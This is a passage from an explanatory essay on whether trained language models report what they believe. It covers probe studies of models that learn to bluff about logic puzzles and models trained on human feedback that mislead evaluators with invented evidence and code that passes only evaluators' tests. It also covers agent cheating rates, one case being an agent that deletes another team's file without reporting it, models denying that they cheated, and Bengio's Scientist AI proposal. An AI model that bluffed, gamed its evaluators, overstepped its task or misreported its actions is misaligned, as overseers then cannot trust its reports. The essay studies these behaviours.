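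The probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle. In a random pair with one puzzle of each kind, the one whose goal followed got the higher score 92–99% of the time, depending on the model. Surface features are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers made each unsolvable puzzle by changing one item in one rule of a solvable one.

However, the scores had shifted. Puzzles whose goal didn't follow had average scores between −18 and −9 in models that stayed honest, but between 2 and 13 in the collapsed models, where the other puzzles averaged 22 to 27. The probe still ranked the puzzles by truth, but at its original cut-off of 0, it now classed 55–98% of the puzzles whose goal didn't follow as ones whose goal did, in agreement with the model's answers.

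Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth but have stopped reporting it. The ranking is good evidence that these models have information their answers don't reflect, but weaker evidence that their answers differ from their beliefs. Before the training, the model's answers were nearly always right, so the probe may have learned to measure how inclined the model was to answer "follows". If training then raised that inclination by a similar amount on every puzzle, the model would answer "follows" every time and the ranking would remain. Bottman and Oblomkov's measurements suggest that early training shifts the verdicts on both kinds of puzzle almost equally. Lu's probes, which followed the model's verdict when it differed from the truth, are another reason to take this possibility seriously.

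A weather forecaster whose employer pays her to predict sunshine might still hesitate more over that forecast on wet days. She may know it will rain and say otherwise, or the money may have made her more optimistic, and you could find out which by seeing whether she takes an umbrella. The equivalent for the models would be a second task that depends on whether D follows but doesn't reward saying that it does. If a collapsed model asserted that D followed but planned as though it didn't, it would be right to call the assertion a bluff.

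The result covers a 3-billion-parameter model on invented puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov report no such probe for code. A false "correct" there may often be a sincere mistake, since the main code model already called a third of buggy programs correct before the reward gave it any reason to bluff. They ran each code setting only once. They left out the step in DeepSeek's method that divides advantages by the spread of the rewards. They calculate that including it would move the break-even point on the puzzles to roughly $r = b$, but they haven't tested this.

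The comparison between $pr$ and $b$ doesn't depend on model size, so it should apply wherever training reinforces above-average answers and rewards unchecked claims. Larger models will have a higher $p$ on tasks like these, which makes them less likely to learn to bluff, but developers also give them harder tasks. The probe result is less certain to carry over, because it depends on how a particular network stores what it has computed.

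### When people do the checking

A person with a few minutes to judge an answer is also a checker, and some wrong answers get past them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how many. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and people with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

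| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by a model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, rewarded by a model of general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate. The reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model's reward used no human ratings but imitated the evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program. The model wrote tangled code that passed the tests people thought of. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden ones. The untrained model's more readable attempt passed 58.3% of the hidden tests but failed its evaluator's first test.

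Practice made valid attempts more successful in the logic puzzles, but here it made wrong answers more successful, because a better defence of a wrong answer earned more reward. Being right also earned reward, since people rejected more than half of the wrong answers in both tasks before training, but the models improved more easily at being persuasive. *The Polite Liar* (2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that human-feedback training rewards satisfaction, so that truth "carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the reward pushes the model towards it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

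We don't know whether the persuasive models were dishonest. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had almost perfectly detected code that another model had been trained to sabotage, but it did little better than chance on their own programming model. This seems to conflict with the result on the logic puzzles, but Bottman and Oblomkov trained their probes on the puzzles themselves, while this one started from a model's activations for "yes" and "no" in reply to whether it was a helpful AI. With only 7 billion parameters, the programming model may also have been unable to tell which of its programs were wrong. If so, there was no hidden belief to find, and the wrong programs were sincere mistakes that happened to be hard to spot.

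In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by controlling what the model was told. Before it advised a shopper, they told it that a product had the feature the customer wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left the matter open. They then trained the model with rewards for immediate customer satisfaction. When Llama 3 8B had been told that the feature was missing, it claimed that the feature was present in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% after. When the matter was left open, it did so in 20.9% of cases before and 84.5% after.

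They also asked the model a multiple-choice question about each product and took the probability of its answer as its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is

$$1-|\rho|,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between those beliefs and what the model tells the customer. An honest speaker scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to deny it. A speaker whose claims have nothing to do with his beliefs, like Frankfurt's bullshitter, scores near 1. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth instead of confused about it.

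Hicks, Humphries and Slater inferred indifference to truth from how ChatGPT was built. This experiment measured that indifference, which increased when the model was rewarded for customer satisfaction. The multiple-choice answers are only more output from the same model. But in some cases the model told the customer that the product had the feature even though its instructions listed the feature as missing.

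### Rewards for admitting doubt

Developers can also design rewards that favor honesty. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The usual reward treats "I don't know" as a failure. Suppose a group of eight responses contains two right answers, three wrong ones and three admissions of ignorance. If everything except a right answer scores −1, the average is −0.5 and training discourages the admissions as strongly as the errors. If the admissions score 0 instead, the average is −0.125 and they score slightly above it.

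These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to help it:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Usual right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Separate payoff for "I don't know" | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The separate reward halved the number of errors compared with the usual reward, while losing fewer than four right answers in a hundred. On a harder set of questions, right answers fell more, from 26.1% to 15.0%, but errors fell from 73.7% to 15.9%.

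A harsher penalty for errors can instead train a model to answer "I don't know" falsely. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school mathematics. Its original accuracy was 70%, which put the break-even penalty at 2.34 points. When trained with four times that penalty, the model answered "I don't know" to at least 99% of the problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. That answer had become the bluff, because it avoided the penalty and nobody checked whether it was true.

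Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence $q$ along with its answer, and rewarded

$$R = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is again the Brier score, so if an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A model that states zero confidence always earns exactly 0, so this reward does contain a safe option, but an honest attempt never pays less.

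Replacing the squared term with the logarithmic loss used in imitation training would let the model score higher by giving answers it could identify as false. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score $0.5-\ln 2$, or −0.19, on average, while an answer sure to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that take several documents to answer, with some of those documents removed. With the usual reward, the model was right 63.0% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, the same gap as if it had always claimed certainty. With the new reward, it was right 62.1% of the time and the gap was 3 points. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the gap was 21 points with the new reward and 46 with the usual one.

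Better calibration helps people decide whether to rely on a model. It is less directly connected to honesty, because the reward depends only on the confidence level the model states and whether its answer is right. Training could improve the model's own estimate of whether it is right, or it could leave that estimate unchanged and teach the model to state a lower confidence level on questions that look difficult.

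### How often current agents cheat

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have more ways than a chatbot to earn a reward they don't deserve. The safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the cheating rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The differences between capable models are so large that frequent cheating can't be an unavoidable result of how developers now train them.

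In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. The cheating rate counts what the agent did, so it doesn't show whether the agent believed the file was unused, knew it was in use, or had no view. An agent can also break a rule openly, without saying anything false, or follow every rule and then lie about its results. A rate of 0.8% is therefore good news about how agents behave when there is a score to gain, but it doesn't measure honesty.

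UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a similar definition in its own tests of hacking skills. A model cheats if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules forbid. The institute treats its counts as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Unlike an action such as deleting a file, a denial is an assertion, so it can be a lie. To show that a denial was a lie, researchers would need evidence that the model still represented its action as a breach of the rules when it answered.

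## A proposal to treat texts as evidence of what was said

Training with graded answers and better rewards usually comes after a model has learned to imitate. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to replace the imitation stage. He and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal that year, is trying to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in most detail. Bengio and his colleagues mainly worry that a model which imitates people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, but their remedy also changes how the model relates to truth.

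Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but it is true that he wrote it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues use this example to explain contextualization, in which a program rewrites each text before training as a record of who said what, where and when. Whether the Sun revolves around the Earth becomes a hidden variable that the model has to infer from the records. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven results enter the data as plain facts.

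Suppose someone filled the internet with flat-Earth pages. An ordinary imitator would become more likely to write that the Earth is flat. A model trained on contextualized records would learn that many people say the Earth is flat, which is weak evidence about its shape if they would say so whether or not it was true.

### Two guidebooks and a museum

Suppose you want to know whether a museum opens on Mondays, and you think it equally likely that it does or doesn't. A guidebook that is right about such things 80% of the time says it does. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds you started with by how much likelier the report is if the claim X is true:

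$$\frac{\Pr(X\mid\text{report})}{\Pr(\text{not }X\mid\text{report})}=\frac{\Pr(X)}{\Pr(\text{not }X)}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{report}\mid X)}{\Pr(\text{report}\mid\text{not }X)}.$$

The last fraction is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the odds become 4 to 1. What a second guidebook adds depends on where its author got the information:

| Reports that the museum opens on Mondays | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
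| One guidebook | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent guidebooks | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Two, with an even chance that the second copied the first | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Two, the second copied from the first | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A copied report adds no evidence because the second book would repeat the first whether or not the museum opened on Mondays. In the third row, the second book agrees with the first 90% of the time if the first is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong, so its agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by only 1.5.

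After two independent reports, the probability that a third independent guidebook also says the museum opens on Mondays is $0.94\times0.8+0.06\times0.2$, or about 76%. A perfect imitator of independent guidebooks would therefore assign that statement a probability of 76%, although the evidence makes it 94% likely to be true. Scientist AI should give either number, depending on whether you ask what the next guidebook will say or whether the museum opens on Mondays.

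### How it would be trained and queried

The central component, called the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. The Predictor is trained to match the probability that Bayes' rule would assign to each statement, given all the records and a broad starting assumption that favours simpler explanations. Nobody can calculate this probability exactly for so many statements, so a neural network has to approximate it.

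A second component, the Explainer, generates possible explanations for a record. For the guidebook, one might be that the author copied an old edition. The explanations must also include the possibility that the claim is true. The Predictor assigns probabilities to the explanations, and training adjusts those probabilities according to how well the explanations account for the data. The model would thus learn about the museum's opening hours when no record states them as a fact.

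The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, so training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world, such as making a forecast come true or pleasing a user. LawZero illustrates the risk this avoids with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make sure it does.

When someone asks a question, separate code decides whether to release the answer. If someone asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, the Predictor might put the chance at 55%. The code would then check how likely releasing that number is to cause harm. If the risk is too high, it would return "noprediction", which withholds information without asserting anything false.

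### What LawZero has shown so far

By late 2026, Scientist AI was mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. They prove that the Predictor will rarely be confident when the ideal Bayesian answer is not, but the proof assumes that training brings the Predictor close to that answer on the questions people ask. Whether training would do so is the hard question, and they leave the experiments for future work.

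Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem also depends on quantities that nobody can directly compute in practice. One is the share of Predictors that are dangerous, among those that fit the target about equally well. To suggest why this share might be tiny, they imagine a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. But if a single misunderstanding of "harm" causes all the errors, the share could be as high as one in a hundred. They say that the figure of $10^{-20000}$ is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence.

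The one experiment described on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 found that existing language models, none of them a Scientist AI, could often detect disturbances to their own activations. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany to continue its research. LawZero (2026) also announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a system that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems.

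### Learning which sources to trust

The museum example took the figure of 80% as given. A real model would have to learn how reliable each source is, usually without being told which of its claims are true. It can learn a surprising amount from how often sources agree. If two sources make independent errors on yes-or-no questions and are right with probabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, they agree with probability

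$$r_1r_2+(1-r_1)(1-r_2).$$

Suppose that, over many yes-or-no questions, guidebooks A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%. A, B and C could then be right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, respectively. But 10%, 20% and 40% fit equally well, because reversing every answer leaves the agreement rates unchanged. The label-free probe of Burns and colleagues had the same problem.

A few known facts can show which solution is right. If the museum's ticket machine recorded sales on several Mondays, guidebook A is probably the 90% source. Bengio and colleagues rely on measurements, medical data and proofs to do this on a larger scale. They also rely on details such as author and date to help the model judge sources it has seldom seen. Using known facts to judge sources works best when the same sources cover both checkable and uncheckable matters. Even then, a guidebook that is excellent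 on opening hours may be poor on local history.

The designers also have to decide what counts as a fact. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact. In 1543, the designers of such a system might have labeled "The Sun orbits the Earth" as verified, and nothing would have led the model to revise it. It would be safer to enter only the astronomers' measurements as facts and let the model infer the orbit, which is closer to what they recommend for scientific theories in general.

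### Errors that every source shares

Contextualization can make the model less sure of an error that everyone makes, though it doesn't remove the error. In the museum example, suppose there is a 10% chance that all the guidebooks copied their Monday hours from one old leaflet, which is right 80% of the time. Otherwise they are independent, as before. If two guidebooks agree that the museum opens on Mondays, it is now 92% likely that it does, but if twenty agree, it is only 82% likely. The probability falls because twenty independent books, each right 80% of the time, would all be right only about 1% of the time, so perfect agreement suggests that they all used the leaflet.

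The probability then stays close to the reliability of the leaflet, however many guidebooks agree. To do better, the model needs evidence that doesn't come from the leaflet, such as the ticket sales. Similarly, records of patients' joints could outweigh any number of people repeating the warning that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, but without such records the model would probably make the same mistake they do.

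Bengio and colleagues accept this. They call the Predictor honest if its answers follow from its data and starting assumptions and are unaffected by their possible effects, and they say that an honest Predictor can be wrong. A shared error would make the Predictor untruthful but not dishonest, much like the man with the encyclopedia, though the Predictor should be less certain than he was.

### Whether the hidden variables mean what the words mean

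In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explains that each hidden variable gets its meaning from a text describing what it should represent. But labelling a variable "the museum opens on Mondays" doesn't guarantee that the network will use it to represent whether the museum does. The variable might instead represent whether careful guidebooks list the museum as open on Mondays. The Predictor would then be a human simulator, reporting people's opinions when asked about facts.

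Bengio and colleagues reply that the variable must fit paraphrases, translations, logical consequences and measurements as well as the guidebooks, and that a distorted meaning that fitted all of these would be more complicated than the plain one. They also argue that people's beliefs generally depend on how things are, so a single fact can explain many separate reports.

This is convincing for opening hours, because tickets, staff rotas and disappointed visitors all leave evidence of when a place was open. It is less convincing for subjects on which almost all the evidence is testimony. Paraphrases and translations don't help much there, since an opinion in a careful guidebook can be translated into French as easily as a fact. These are also the subjects on which we most want to distinguish truth from informed opinion.

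They propose testing for this by asking about the same claim in both forms. For example, "A day on Mercury lasts longer than its year" should get a high probability, while "Most people would say that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year" should get a low one. To rule out a model that simulates experts, the test would also need claims that experts got wrong and later measurements corrected, with those measurements kept out of the training data.

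Even a Predictor that passed might not report everything it represents. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since some information in the network may never appear in the Explainer's sentences. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also warns that a system rewarded for true answers during training may still behave dishonestly in unfamiliar situations. A Predictor that matches the ideal Bayesian probabilities counts as honest in Bengio's sense, but matching them on most questions doesn't guarantee that it reports what it believes.

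### Estimating without experimenting

Careful inference can't replace every experiment. Suppose every record of a blicket machine shows blocks A and B placed on it together, and the machine lights up each time. If one block is enough, the records can't show whether it is A or B, so a good estimator would be uncertain. Anyone who put A on the machine alone would learn more than the estimator could from another thousand such records.

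Fornasiere and colleagues say that Scientist AI does not perform experiments or want to learn more than its data imply. People or separate, openly written code could ask it which test would be most informative, run that test, and give it the result as context or in a later training set. This arrangement would be enough for science, but the truth-seeking conduct would belong to the arrangement as a whole, and the Predictor would contribute only estimates. GPT-5 came closer to truth-seeking conduct by itself when it chose its own tests on the nexiom machine. The Predictor could be honest without such conduct.

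### What the proposal concedes to the sceptic

Bengio and colleagues broadly agree with the sceptic that ordinary imitation teaches a model to match what people write. Their design also fits the premise that belief aims at truth, since it is meant to produce states whose function is to estimate what is true. They aim to change the training so that the premise about imitation no longer applies to the system they build.

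Rewriting the texts would not be enough. A contextualized record such as "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is true, and Hofweber and colleagues suggest training on text chosen for being true as one way a model might come to have beliefs. But a developer could make almost any collection of texts true by putting "someone wrote that" in front of every sentence. A next-word predictor trained on the result might gain beliefs about who wrote what, but its training would do no more than before to make it accurate about the Sun.

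The hidden variables have to be what separates this proposal from ordinary imitation. Ravfogel's four-token network developed something like one without being explicitly trained to. Scientist AI would have a named hidden variable for every claim, so people could ask about it. Where measurements or proofs are available, training can compare the model's estimates with them directly, so the objective itself rewards accuracy. Elsewhere, training can score a hidden variable only by how well it explains what people said. Any aim at truth there would lie in the variable's function and would depend on the truth being the best explanation of those statements.
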